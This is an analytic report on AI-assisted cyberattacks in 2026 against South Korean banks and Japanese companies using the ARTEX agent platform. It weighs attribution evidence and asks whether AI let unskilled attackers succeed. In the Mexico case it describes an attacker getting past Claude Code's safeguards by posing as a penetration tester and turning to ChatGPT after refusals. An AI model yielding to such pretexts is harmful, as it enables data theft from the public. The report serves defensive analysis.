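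The 80 percent figure matters less than the share of other users. An attacker might drop the tool after CrowdStrike's report exposed it, but cutting the figure to 40 percent would only halve the final odds. Raising the share of other users from 2 to 40 percent would divide those odds by 20.

How strongly the shared use of ARTEX points to a shared attacker depends on what proportion of the attackers targeting similar Japanese companies at the time used it. That proportion is unclear, but the tool was already fairly widespread. ThreatRoundup's figures imply that scans had found 831 ARTEX consoles before the developer removed the code on 8 October. If a tenth of those belonged to attackers, in line with TechRadar's cautious indicator of misuse, there would have been about 80 attack servers. Microsoft and Amazon have also described other groups using the tool. This makes it hard to treat ARTEX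 as one attacker's signature.

The way investigators find servers can weaken the clue further. The example above assumes that they examined one server and found ARTEX on it. Suppose instead that they examined servers belonging to ten unconnected attackers, each with a 2 percent chance of using ARTEX. The chance that at least one of them used it would be about 18 percent. Finding ARTEX somewhere in the group would then raise the odds that the Korean attacker was among the ten from 1:4 to only slightly better than even. GMO Ierae did not say how many servers it had examined in all, so the size of this effect in the real case is unknown.

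A further clue adds little to the case for a shared attacker if it usually accompanies the use of ARTEX. Suppose GMO Ierae found that the Japanese server used a DeepSeek Flash model, as in the South Korean attack. This match would be weak evidence, because the FBI reported that these models dominated on the attacker-controlled ARTEX consoles whose analyses it had reviewed. If 70 percent of other ARTEX users chose such a model and the Korean attacker would do so 90 percent of the time, the match would multiply the odds of a shared attacker by less than 1.3.

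### The investigation that found about 1,000 servers

JPCERT/CC and overseas security firms began looking for servers of this kind in early October. The Straits Times reported on 15 November that they had found about 1,000 servers, online since October, that they suspected were bases for AI-driven attacks. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted AI platforms such as ARTEX.

The servers appeared to be searching for weaknesses in websites around the world and trying to steal configuration files, which may contain passwords or keys to other systems. Some publicly accessible servers also held tools for testing systems and for analysing phone apps, the method the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology had warned about on 13 October.

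These findings weaken the case for a single attacker. If hundreds of servers hosted ARTEX or similar platforms, it is much less surprising to find ARTEX on both a server in Japan and one used against South Korea. Ken Sajo, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, expected more sophisticated attacks and said that attackers were still at an early stage of using AI. As more attackers adopt such tools, finding a particular tool will be less useful for identifying who used it.

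The figure of 1,000 counts servers, not attackers. Servers are cheap to rent, so one operator may run many. If every operator had seven, the number GMO Ierae appears to assign to a single group, 1,000 servers would mean about 140 operators, but if each had 100, there would be ten. The total may also include researchers' or testers' machines, since JPCERT/CC described the servers as suspected attack bases.

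The investigation also does not supply the missing percentage for the worked example. JPCERT/CC found AI tools on the servers it identified, so how often ARTEX appeared on them shows its popularity among people who use such tools, but many attackers may not use an AI agent at all. If 10 percent of the relevant attackers used agents and 70 percent of those chose ARTEX, its overall share would be 7 percent, and the odds in the example would rise to nearly 3 to 1 in favour of one attacker. If 60 percent used agents instead, the share would be 42 percent and the odds would stay slightly below 1 to 2.

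The timing also makes the figure harder to apply. The Korean attacks began in late September, but the investigation covered servers online since October, and some operators may have discovered ARTEX through publicity about the attacks. So the tool was probably a somewhat better clue to a shared attacker in September than by November.

The narrow targeting in both countries slightly supports the one-attacker reading. The servers that GMO Ierae found concentrated on Japan, and the attacker in the Korean case concentrated on South Korea, whereas the servers that JPCERT/CC reported seem to have targeted websites worldwide. If most ARTEX users attack any country they can, a focus on one country is unusual. But the worldwide description covers JPCERT/CC's servers as a group, and it would also fit if each server focused on a different country.

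Investigators also found traces of an Anthropic programming tool on one of the servers. The Korean attacker used Claude Code, so finding it alongside ARTEX might help identify that operator elsewhere. It is unclear whether this server also ran ARTEX, whom it was used to attack, or whether it was one of the two that CrowdStrike had already described. Claude Code is also popular, so its presence alone would be weak evidence of a link.

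### What evidence would decide the matter

Investigators could look for a stronger link in the attackers' accounts with AI model providers. To use a hosted model, an ARTEX installation needs a key, a secret code that identifies which customer to charge. If servers in the Japanese and Korean campaigns held the same key, both would have been using one account, and the provider could check who had opened it and when. Investigators would first have to rule out theft, because Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, and two criminals might use the same stolen key.

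The keys that operators use to log in to their servers could be even more useful. Often the operator keeps a private key and the server stores a matching public one. If servers in both campaigns stored the same public key, the same person or team could log in to both. Investigators would need to rule out an innocent explanation here too, because a hosting company or the maker of a ready-made server setup may put its own key on many customers' machines.

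Private files can also connect servers. Finding the same Chinese instructions for Claude Code on a Japanese attack server would be strong evidence of a shared attacker, unless the attacker had copied them from a public source. Session histories that showed someone working on Korean banks and Japanese shops in the same conversation would be even stronger evidence.

Stolen data would link the campaigns most clearly if investigators found records from both countries on one server before anyone offered them for sale. A seller advertising both sets of data on Telegram would be weaker evidence, because dealers buy from many thieves. To tell a thief from a dealer, investigators could compare when the data left each company with when the earliest copy appeared on the seller's machine.

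Payments could connect the servers to a person, because the operator has to pay for servers and perhaps for models, and expects to be paid for the data. If a single cryptocurrency wallet paid for servers in both campaigns, or received the proceeds of both, that would be strong evidence that the attackers are linked, although the wallet might belong to a middleman who rents out servers or sells data for others. Police, unlike a private security firm, have legal channels for seeking customer records from hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, so they may learn more from the information GMO Ierae gave to law enforcement than the firm could on its own.

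Finding no match would be less conclusive than finding one, because an attacker who sets up a separate server for each campaign, as GMO Ierae thinks this one does, may also use separate accounts and wallets.

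## What is known about China's part

There is no firm link between the two campaigns, so CrowdStrike's findings about the language and possible location of the attacker who targeted South Korea cannot be applied to the attacks on Japan. In Japan's case, the established connection to China is that the tool on one attack server came from there.

For the Korean campaign, people make four different claims about China, and the evidence for them ranges from very strong to none at all.

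| Claim about the Korean campaign | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A developer in China made the tool | The developer's releases and public statements | Very strong |
| The attacker speaks Chinese | Instructions to AI programs, written in Chinese | Moderate |
| The attacker lives in China | Personal details typed into a request for a résumé | Weak and unconfirmed |
| The Chinese state took part | None made public | None |

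### The tool's origin

The developer's releases and statements establish that ARTEX comes from China. Jeong (2026), in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*, reports that some web servers used in the Korean attacks contained a Chinese title meaning roughly "ARTEX autonomous penetration testing console". The tool had also won a contest in China in September for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems.

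The title probably came with the software, so an operator who knew no Chinese would leave the same text on a server after installing a standard copy. It helps confirm which tool was there, but is not separate evidence of the attacker's language. The contest may have brought ARTEX to some attackers' attention, although others were already using it in August. Winning a prize does not make ARTEX a government project, and it is unclear who ran the contest.

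### The attacker's language

CrowdStrike judged that the attacker in the South Korean case was probably a Chinese speaker with a financial motive, but did not name a group. According to The Korea Times, the company made this assessment "with moderate confidence based on the use of the Chinese-developed tool ARTEX" and on Chinese-language prompts (the text a user types to an AI model).

The use of ARTEX is the weaker of these grounds, because many other people were running it. The original interface was in Chinese, so Chinese speakers were probably overrepresented among early users, which makes a Chinese-speaking attacker somewhat more likely. But anyone could translate the interface, and the models that ARTEX calls work in many languages.

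The prompts are better evidence because people usually write to an AI program in whatever language is easiest for them, and this attacker probably did not expect strangers to read the sessions. Someone could write in Chinese to mislead investigators, but the deception would also require leaving the folders open on purpose. It is unclear which of the prompts were in Chinese. This matters because the attacker could have copied the file of instructions for Claude Code from a Chinese guide, but would not have needed to copy a question about where to sell stolen Korean data.

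"Moderate confidence" describes the strength of the evidence, while "likely" describes how probable the conclusion is. US intelligence agencies generally use "moderate confidence" for judgements based on credible and plausible information that lacks enough corroboration for a higher rating. Similarly, a weather forecaster might put the chance of rain at 70 percent but have little confidence in that number because half the weather stations aren't working. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike partly mixed the two meanings when he explained the company's moderate confidence as a likelihood above 50 percent.

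CrowdStrike also uses "moderate confidence" for predictions. Its *Unveiling WARP PANDA*, a report on a group that the company links to China, predicts with moderate confidence that the group will keep collecting intelligence. Each rating applies to a single judgement, and two judgements with the same rating may rest on very different kinds of evidence.

The judgement in the Korean case covers the attacker's language and motive, but the reasons given for it concern only language. The evidence for a financial motive is the questions about marketplaces and Telegram groups. If the chance that both parts of the judgement are right is above 50 percent, each part alone must be at least that likely. The quoted assessment does not cover where the attacker lives.

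### Where the attacker lives

The suggestion that the attacker lives in mainland China comes from a Claude Code session in which the user asked for a security researcher's résumé. *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the details in the session included a Telegram account, age, education and a location in Guangdong province. The age given was 26, and the university was also in Guangdong.

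At least one of the details was wrong. Lee reports that the user first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, then gave the age as 26. The user may have made a typing mistake, or may be a 19-year-old who wanted to look more experienced to an employer. The user may also have invented the person or used somebody else's details.

Two accounts of CrowdStrike's view differ in emphasis but can both be true. According to AsiaOne, CrowdStrike said the details "likely belonged to the attacker", while Stanciuc reports that CrowdStrike could not firmly link them to the attacker.

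Kim (2026) reports in *금융권 해킹범, 中 광둥성 거주 26세 男 추정* that the attacker wanted the résumé to include the results of the hacking. If those results match the thefts from the banks, the person at the keyboard was probably the attacker or somebody who worked with the attacker. The name, age and address would still be in doubt, because a criminal who advertises stolen data as work experience has good reason to use a false identity. But the contact details may have worked, since an employer would need them to reach the applicant.

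Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. His denial doesn't establish whether he was involved. Police could check the details in the report against account records, but the attacker may have used the details of someone who had nothing to do with the banks.

The attack addresses are even less useful for working out where the attacker is based. Jeong reports that the attacker used about 20 IP addresses in more than ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. According to Lee, South Korean police had identified 28 addresses by 8 October. The police said that most of these were used to hide the attacker's real traces, and warned that an IP address alone cannot establish an attacker's location. The same caution applies to the main server in Hong Kong.

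The police figure also complicates the comparison with Japan, where the attackers switched among hundreds of addresses. If the Korean attacker used 28 or more, the campaigns differ less than CrowdStrike's finding of a single address suggests. The police may also have counted addresses from attacks that CrowdStrike did not study.

### The Chinese state

CrowdStrike did not accuse the Chinese government of the attacks on South Korean banks. It titled its report "Unknown Threat Actor", although it gives groups it links to China names ending in "Panda". The attacker's questions about selling data and the request for a résumé fit a criminal working for personal gain better than an intelligence officer. The attacker could also be a hacker who occasionally works for a government and steals on the side, but no public evidence supports this.

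Three weeks later, on 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) did link ARTEX to a Chinese group, but in a separate case. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), The Hacker News' summary of the findings, describes the attackers as state-sponsored. From 17 October the group used the tool against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and US companies in fields such as semiconductors and defence. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of them.

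CrowdStrike first identified Vapor Panda in February 2021, more than five years before ARTEX existed, so it could compare the new campaign with the group's earlier work. The attackers installed BLOODALCHEMY, malware derived from an older program called ShadowPad, at the nine organisations. Such malware is a more distinctive clue to the attackers' identity than a free tool with thousands of copies. The targets also fit espionage, since stolen foreign ministry records are worth more to a government than to someone selling data on Telegram.

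The attackers in both campaigns connected ARTEX to DeepSeek and used at least one other model, but this is weak evidence of a link because attackers who ran ARTEX usually chose DeepSeek. Vapor Panda's campaign began more than two weeks after the Korean attacks, and nine days after the developer had withdrawn the code amid worldwide publicity, so a state-linked group may simply have adopted a tool that a criminal had shown to be useful. The Vapor Panda case shows that investigators who find ARTEX on a server cannot determine from that alone whether the attacker is a criminal or a state-linked group.

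### How headlines changed the finding

Reuters began its story by saying that the suspected attacker "may be" based in China, and The Straits Times kept "may be" in its headline. AsiaOne ran the story under a headline in which CrowdStrike "says China-based suspect used AI tools", which presented the possible location as established and attributed it to CrowdStrike.

Kim's headline translates roughly as "Financial-sector hacker presumed to be 26-year-old man living in Guangdong, China". "Presumed" expresses much more certainty than "may be". The headline also describes the person as a man, although the résumé details reported by Reuters and Lee do not include the person's sex. It has no room for the inconsistent birth date, which is the best reason to doubt the other details.

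Chinese outlets changed CrowdStrike's finding in a different way. The company had described one unidentified attacker who probably spoke Chinese. A Reuters journalist asked about its report at the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing on 8 October. According to Wallstreetcn's *美公司指控中国个人和机构用AI工具攻击韩国金融机构，外交部回应* (2026), the question concerned accusations against Chinese individuals and "relevant institutions". China News Service's *美公司指控中国机构用AI攻击韩国金融机构 外交部回应* (2026) mentioned only institutions. Readers of the Chinese coverage could easily conclude that an American company had blamed Chinese organisations without offering evidence.

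### What the police and the Chinese government have said

South Korean police began a preliminary inquiry on 1 October, the day of the first news reports, and opened a formal investigation five days later. On 9 October they expanded the team from 28 people to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, according to Seo (2026), in *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*. The police said their work with other countries included blocking the attack servers, but did not name the countries.

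The case may also move from the police to a new South Korean agency for serious crimes, which started work on 2 October. The agency's head can demand a case at any stage of the police investigation. Police rejected the suggestion that this could cause delays or confusion, saying they would pursue the suspect until any transfer and the new agency would do so afterwards.

As of 8 October the South Korean authorities had not identified or charged anyone. It is unclear whether they have since made an arrest or asked China for legal help. China's answer to such a request could be useful, because Chinese companies may hold records on the attacker's model accounts. A refusal would be hard to interpret, since governments turn down such requests for many reasons other than protecting a hacker.

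Whether Japanese police have formed a view on the nationality of the attackers in Japan is not clear either.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in answer to the Reuters question that she did not know the specifics. She said that China opposes hacking as a matter of principle and combats it under the law, and that it opposes even more strongly the spreading of false information for political purposes. She also called for international cooperation and new rules, saying that AI was deeply affecting cybersecurity.

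Mao neither admitted nor denied what CrowdStrike had found. Her remark about false information may not have been a judgment on the report, since she used much the same language the next day on another subject. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026) reports that, when asked about US Department of Justice remarks on hacking from China, she again said that China opposes and combats hacking under the law and opposes disinformation for political ends. The similarity suggests a standard reply, which is poor evidence of what the government knows about a particular case. Only her call for new rules on AI seems to have been specific to the Korean question.

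### The breach at GMO Internet Group

GMO Ierae's parent company, GMO Internet Group, was also attacked in the same weeks, but investigators are considering a different country's involvement. On 20 October, one day after GMO Ierae reported finding ARTEX on an attack server, the parent company confirmed that someone had broken into Onamae.com Desktop Cloud. The service rents out desktops that run in a data centre, and investors use them for trading. An intruder who controls one may be able to reach the user's trading accounts as well as their personal data.

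The attackers published a customer's personal details on a website after GMO Internet refused a demand for payment, Jiji Press reports in *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026). GMO worked with other companies on the problem and confirmed early on 28 October that the site was offline.

News On Japan's *GMO President Apologizes Over Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Kumagai, the group's head, apologised at a press conference on 2 November for the leak and for "the loss of customer assets through malicious activity". He also admitted that specialists at GMO Ierae had pointed out problems with the system about two years earlier and that the company had failed to act on them. The group therefore had the expertise to find the weaknesses, and the warning came long before ARTEX could be downloaded.

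Investigators are examining several possibilities, including a hacking group linked to North Korea. According to News On Japan, a senior GMO executive said on 2 November that investigators had found various clues, but no one had announced a definite attribution. Without details of the clues, outsiders cannot judge how strong the case against North Korea is.

A ransom demand or a theft from customers does not rule out a state attacker, contrary to a common argument about the South Korean banks. Investigators have attributed many attacks on banks and cryptocurrency businesses to North Korean groups. The argument is stronger for China, whose known state-linked groups mostly collect intelligence. CrowdStrike's finding of a financial motive therefore makes a Chinese state operation less likely, but does not rule it out.

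There is no confirmed link between the GMO breach and ARTEX. Counting the breach among the ARTEX attacks because of its date, or because the name GMO appears in both stories, would blame a Chinese tool for a break-in that may have come from North Korea. Likewise, if investigators confirm that a North Korean group breached GMO, that would not make North Korea a suspect in the ARTEX attacks on the companies GMO Ierae found listed as targets, without separate evidence about those attacks.

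## Whether AI let an unskilled attacker do this

Nobody has confirmed who attacked the South Korean banks. According to The Straits Times, CrowdStrike thought the suspect used AI to break into the institutions and probably lacked the skill to carry out the campaign without it.

The claim that AI let an unskilled attacker do this is often confused with two others: that AI lets skilled attackers do more in the same time, and that AI finds weaknesses people would miss. Each claim has different consequences for defenders. If AI mainly saves time, known kinds of criminals will attack more companies. If it replaces skill, many more people will become capable of an attack. If it finds weaknesses that experts overlook, a company that has passed a competent penetration test may still be open to attack.

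CrowdStrike has made claims about both skill and speed in the same case. In the passage Coker quotes from its written report, CrowdStrike addresses speed, saying that AI tools can help a financially motivated attacker carry out "multiple intrusions within a short time span". Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike made the same point the next day, telling reporters that AI allowed "one human to target many customers", according to Claims Journal. Both statements would apply equally to an expert attacker.

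### How skilled the attacker was

The attacker made elementary mistakes, such as leaving folders open to the internet on both servers. The attacker also seemed new to the trade in stolen data, and asked an AI program where thieves usually sell Korean records. A professional would more likely have known the market beforehand. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that the attacker's records showed no specific plan to make money. CrowdStrike's view that the motive was financial could still be right, because a thief may take data in the hope of selling it and only then look for a buyer.

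These are signs of an inexperienced criminal, but they are weaker evidence of an inexperienced hacker. A capable programmer may know nothing about selling data on Telegram, and skilled people also leave folders open.

The attacker also showed some competence. They used one server for control and another for the attacks, and connected two agent programs to models from three companies. Bot Mutiny quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. This takes more knowledge than using a chatbot, though a patient hobbyist could manage it with a guide or an AI program's help.

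The résumé is weak evidence of the attacker's skill, because nobody has confirmed its details and people exaggerate on résumés. If the details are genuine, the attacker had a university education and wanted to work in security research, which might suggest some training.

The technical questions in the attacker's AI sessions would be better evidence. The attacker was probably a beginner if they repeatedly asked what ordinary error messages meant, but probably not if they corrected the agent's mistakes. CrowdStrike read the sessions, so Meyers's judgement that the attacker's capabilities were "not terribly sophisticated" deserves some weight. But the prompts described in the news coverage are mostly about selling data and finding a job, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. The attacker more likely than not had limited technical skill, but the public evidence does not justify calling them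 a novice.

### What the AI did

Meyers made the claim most strongly in a video interview with The Korea Herald on 20 October. Moon asked what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do, and Meyers answered, "All of it." Moon's article cites two examples, finding vulnerabilities in websites and carrying out SQL injection, which both used to require specialist knowledge. Meyers said the AI had supplied many of the skills a person once needed to do such work by hand.

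"All of it" makes sense as a description of the technical steps in the break-ins, but it cannot cover the whole crime, because a person still had to set up the servers, connect the models and give the agents a target. This reading fits Coker's account that the attacker mainly used ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and compromise particular services. AhnLab also showed in a laboratory test that the tool can get into a weak server after a few short instructions.

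Neither source establishes how often the attacker stepped in. An operator who suggests the right next move whenever the agent gets stuck is supplying much of the skill, while one who only types "continue" is relying on the AI for it. A bank's logs would look the same in both cases.

Meyers's example of SQL injection also doesn't match the best-documented break-in, at Shinhan, where the attacker reportedly got past an identity check. Meyers may have been thinking of another institution, or of attempts that failed. It is unclear which of the Korean break-ins the AI carried out from start to finish.

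### Whether older tools would have been enough

Free programs have automated parts of this work for many years. One of them, sqlmap, tests for SQL injection and can copy data from the database if it finds a vulnerability. The user has to choose a suitable page and understand the results, but does not have to write the injection.

Young and inexperienced attackers used SQL injection long before language models could help them. In 2015 attackers used it to steal the data of more than 150,000 customers of the British telecommunications company TalkTalk, and a teenager later pleaded guilty to offences connected with the attack. So the use of SQL injection to break into a large company is not in itself evidence that AI made up for an attacker's lack of skill.

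The attacker at Shinhan reportedly bypassed an identity check and requested thousands of records under different customer numbers. Making the requests takes only a short script, which a beginner could copy from the internet. Bypassing the check was harder, because the attacker had to study how the page exchanged data with the bank and notice that the server would reply to someone who had not passed the check. Courses in web security teach people to look for this kind of flaw, but older scanners are bad at finding it. If AI replaced skill at Shinhan, it most likely did so at this step.

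Without AI, the attacker could also have taken a course, hired someone or bought stolen login details. These options take time or money and may not have worked against the Korean banks, but they make it hard to prove that the attacker "could not otherwise have breached" them. The weaker claim that this person would not have breached so many institutions in two weeks without AI is easier to defend.

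### How weak the targets were

In the same interview, Meyers said that AI had given the attacker the ability to carry out the attacks, but that they succeeded because of "no security and poor hygiene on those systems". Both can be true, since a break-in may need both a capable tool and a neglected target. But an attacker needs less skill, and less help from AI, when the target is poorly secured.

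Shinhan's page had an identity check, although it failed, so "no security" is probably too strong. A flawed check might stop a casual visitor but not someone with a few months' training, and an AI agent could plausibly make up for a beginner's lack of that training.

Two large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attacks but lost no data. Nobody has established that the person behind the successful attacks also targeted these banks. If that person did, with the same tools, then AI gave them access to poorly defended systems but not to large banks in general. Most of the targeting by the group that Microsoft studied also failed, which suggests that ARTEX has similar limits when more experienced attackers use it.

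### Three attack bases aimed at Japan

Trend Micro analysed three servers used against Japanese organisations and distinguished AI's role from the weaknesses that let attackers in. Its researchers, Joseph C Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa, wrote that attackers were still getting in the same way as before, through old systems exposed to the internet and faulty settings.

| Operation | What the AI did | What is known of the operator | Weaknesses used or sought |
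|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI platform, October | Ran the process from first survey to data theft and written reports | Skill unclear | Weaknesses that the platform found and then checked |
| 24-day campaign, August–September | Helped with planning and building tools | A person led the work | Default login on a mapping server, among others |
| At least six campaigns, January–October | Helped write tools and scripts | Experienced, with established working habits | Published flaws, management functions and passwords left in configuration files |

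The CyberStrikeAI operation is the best candidate for a case in which AI replaced skill. According to The Hacker News, the platform handled everything from looking for weaknesses to controlling the machines it had entered and keeping access to them. It could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. Foreign attackers once needed a Japanese speaker to make such pages convincing, so here AI supplied a skill unrelated to hacking. Nobuo Miwa of the security firm S&J told The Straits Times that AI had largely erased the language barriers that once hindered foreign hackers.

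In that operation, the platform carried out "validation activity" against at least 19 organisations, meaning it checked whether suspected weaknesses were real. It did not necessarily break into all 19. An expert might also have chosen the platform to save time, so the amount of automation does not indicate how much the operator knew.

In the August and September campaign, the attacker got into the mapping server using its default login, which takes almost no skill with or without AI. The attacker also targeted services that run AI models, apparently to get a lot of computing capacity cheaply. AI may have made more difference to the planning and the tools than to getting into the mapping server.

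The operator of the longest-running campaigns was clearly skilled. They attacked network equipment from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, and kept lists of possible targets in countries as far apart as France, Qatar and Colombia. This case supports the speed claim and is evidence that not every AI-assisted attacker is a beginner.

The operator with the best-documented experience delegated the least to AI. This would be expected if AI makes up for missing skill, but three servers are too few to show a pattern. The researchers' conclusion is closer to the speed claim. They think AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and an attacker can now try thousands of them at once.

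### Other attacks that used AI

Several other cases from 2026 bear on the three claims. In February, Bloomberg and others reported that an attacker had used Claude against Mexican government agencies and taken tax records and other data on more than 195 million people. That is well above Mexico's population, so if the figure is right, it must include duplicates or old records. Sasaki (2026), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, discusses this case in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (roughly, "The impact of scaling through AI misuse in advanced cyberattack campaigns, and countermeasures").

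Gambit Security, which investigated the attack, said that to get around Claude Code's safeguards, the attacker had posed as a penetration tester or as someone looking for flaws for a reward. The attacker also turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused a request. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco both denied being breached, and by mid-May the government had published no details.

If Gambit's account is accurate, the attacker needed persistence and some skill at handling AI models, which is different from hacking skill and probably easier to learn. The attacker in the Korean case may have needed less of both, since the FBI noted that DeepSeek Flash models lacked guardrails. But getting past a model's refusals does not show whether a person could have carried out the break-in without AI.

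Trend Micro's study of two campaigns in Latin America gives better evidence that AI can do the skilled work, since AI agents carried out every stage of the attacks. It does not show what the attackers could have done without AI. It covers attacks on government bodies in the same region as the Mexican case, so the two accounts may overlap and should not count as fully independent.

The most relevant case for the discovery claim is one Google announced on 12 May, described in Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report*. Google said it had found the first attacker to develop a zero-day exploit with AI. A zero-day exploit is attack code for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not had time to fix. Google believed that a criminal group was preparing to use the code in a large attack, and it found traces of AI in the code. This is good evidence that AI helped write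 the exploit, but not that human researchers would have missed the flaw. In Japan, the Macnica group found no sign that AI had discovered unknown flaws in common software.

The speed claim has more support. The same article reports that APT45, a hacking group backed by North Korea, used AI to check thousands of pieces of attack code. Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) quotes Robert McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at TrendAI, as saying that AI had become "a teammate embedded in the operation itself". The state-backed groups in that roundup had capable staff before they had AI.

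John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that it was safe to assume all attackers were using AI in some capacity. If he is even roughly right, evidence that an attacker used AI reveals almost nothing about their skill.

### Whose files investigators find

The evidence about attackers' skill comes mostly from people who failed to protect their own servers, so it may overrepresent beginners. For example, a group of 100 attackers who use AI agents might include 20 beginners and 80 experienced attackers. If half of the beginners but only one in twenty of the experienced attackers left their files open, investigators could read the files of ten beginners and four experienced attackers. Beginners would then make up about 70 percent of the known cases but only 20 percent of the attackers.

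These numbers are invented, and the real bias may be smaller. Trend Micro's researchers found an experienced operator's server exposed, so experienced attackers can be careless too. JPCERT/CC's wider search for attack servers may include more careful attackers than a study of open folders does. But the investigation, as The Straits Times reports it, counted the servers and described their tools without assessing the skill of the people running them.

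Records of AI sessions can also make attackers look less skilled than earlier hackers. In 2015, someone unsure where to sell stolen data might have asked a friend or searched a forum, and investigators would rarely have found the question. An attacker who asks an AI program everything may leave a complete list of what they did not know, so comparing the two can exaggerate the decline in skill.

The evidence also leaves out attackers who failed. If a thousand beginners downloaded ARTEX and one broke into several banks, AI would have done little for the average beginner, though the harm to the banks would still be serious. If ten tried and five succeeded, the tool would be far more powerful. Either could produce a case like the Korean one. The number of running copies is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth, because the number of beginners among the operators is unknown.

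### How to measure the effect

A controlled experiment could measure how well similar people perform without AI, which researchers cannot learn from real cases. Researchers would recruit people with basic computer skills and no hacking training, then randomly assign them to two groups. One group would have a search engine and older free tools such as sqlmap, and the other would have the same tools plus an AI agent. Both would try to retrieve a planted record from isolated copies of realistic websites within a fixed time, such as two days.

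The comparison would give a direct estimate of how often a successful beginner needed the AI. If *a* is the success rate with AI and *b* the rate without it, then

share of AI-assisted successes that needed AI = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*

The formula assumes that AI never makes someone fail who would have succeeded without it. The invented results below show how much the answer depends on the group without AI.

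| Success without AI | Success with AI | Share of successes that needed AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 83% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 45% | 60% | 25% |

By this measure, a beginner who succeeded "would probably not" have managed without AI only if AI more than doubles the success rate. Beginners with AI succeed equally often in every row, so showing that beginners can break in with an agent is not enough to show that AI made this much difference. CrowdStrike's judgement about the Korean attacker concerns the success rate without AI, which nobody observed.

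A small experiment could detect a very large effect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent threshold for false alarms and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), about a dozen people per group would be enough to distinguish 10 percent from 60 percent. Distinguishing 45 percent from 60 percent would take about 170 per group.

The experiment would also need skilled testers and well-defended sites. If experts with AI finish in an hour what used to take them a day, that supports the speed claim. If beginners with AI succeed only on neglected sites, then poor security, which Meyers pointed to, explains much of their success. If experts without AI repeatedly miss a flaw that an agent finds, that supports the discovery claim. The researchers should repeat the test as new models appear, because the results may soon be out of date.

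National statistics are a cruder measure. South Korea recorded 1,236 cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, 20 percent more than a year earlier, but The Straits Times reports that server hacking fell. The growth came from ransomware and attacks that flood a site with traffic. If AI had already enabled many beginners to break into servers, server hacking would probably have risen. But the figures end just before ARTEX appeared, and they include only incidents that victims noticed and reported. The second half of the year will be hard to compare with the first, because banks and regulators have been searching much harder for breaches since October.

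CrowdStrike could use the session histories it already has to count how many technical decisions came from the operator and how many from the model, note how often the operator had to get a stalled agent working again, and compare the failed attempts with the successful ones. Its researchers could then give beginners the same models and starting instructions and have them try to break into copies of the systems that the attacker entered. If most of the beginners got in, and few did so with older tools alone, the claim about the Korean attacker would have much stronger support.

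## South Korea's response

South Korea's authorities had to act before they knew who had attacked the banks or how much of the work AI had done. Lee reports that the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) began an urgent inspection of Shinhan on 1 October, the day the bank announced its breach. On 2 October the Financial Services Commission (FSC) called an emergency meeting with the FSS, the Financial Security Institute and the main banks and card companies. Do (2026) reports in *개보법 강화 직후 시중은행 줄줄이 정보유출⋯제재 여부 촉각* that the FSC told the firms to check every system exposed to the outside and to look for any way to reach internal data without logging in. It also told them to share the attackers' addresses and methods quickly.

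President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation on 4 October and told officials to draw up countermeasures (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks*). That week he also warned that amateurs could "use AI to breach systems with ease even without specialised skills" (quoted in Sim and Teo). The public evidence about the Korean attacker does not support a claim this strong.

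The government was also worried about companies outside finance. Kim (2026), in *정부, 금융권 해킹에 비상대응체계 가동…기업 2.8만곳에 보안점검 권고 메일 발송*, reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency moved to 24-hour operations and that 28,000 companies received emails advising them to check their security.

### Inspections and warnings to customers

By 8 October the regulators had reviewed 555 financial companies in 12 security areas and found deficiencies at 130, or 23.4 percent. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park Han-sol, 2026) lists the common faults as missing security updates, poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer support, no round-the-clock monitoring, and gaps in the login and access checks on external systems. Shin Jin-chang, the FSC's secretary general, called it "deeply troubling" that companies still failed basic requirements after repeated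 warnings, including those after a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025.

The true share of companies with deficiencies may be higher. The Straits Times describes a 12-point self-assessment that the FSC ordered at about the same time. If the figure comes from that assessment, it relies on companies' own answers, which would omit faults in any systems they had forgotten.

The FSC's next round of checks, due by the end of November, covered 580 companies. The FSS planned to send all its IT specialists to verify the work. It also extended the checks to businesses not covered by the main law on electronic finance, such as insurance agencies, moneylenders and cryptocurrency firms (Seong, 2026, *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진*). The results of this second round are unclear.

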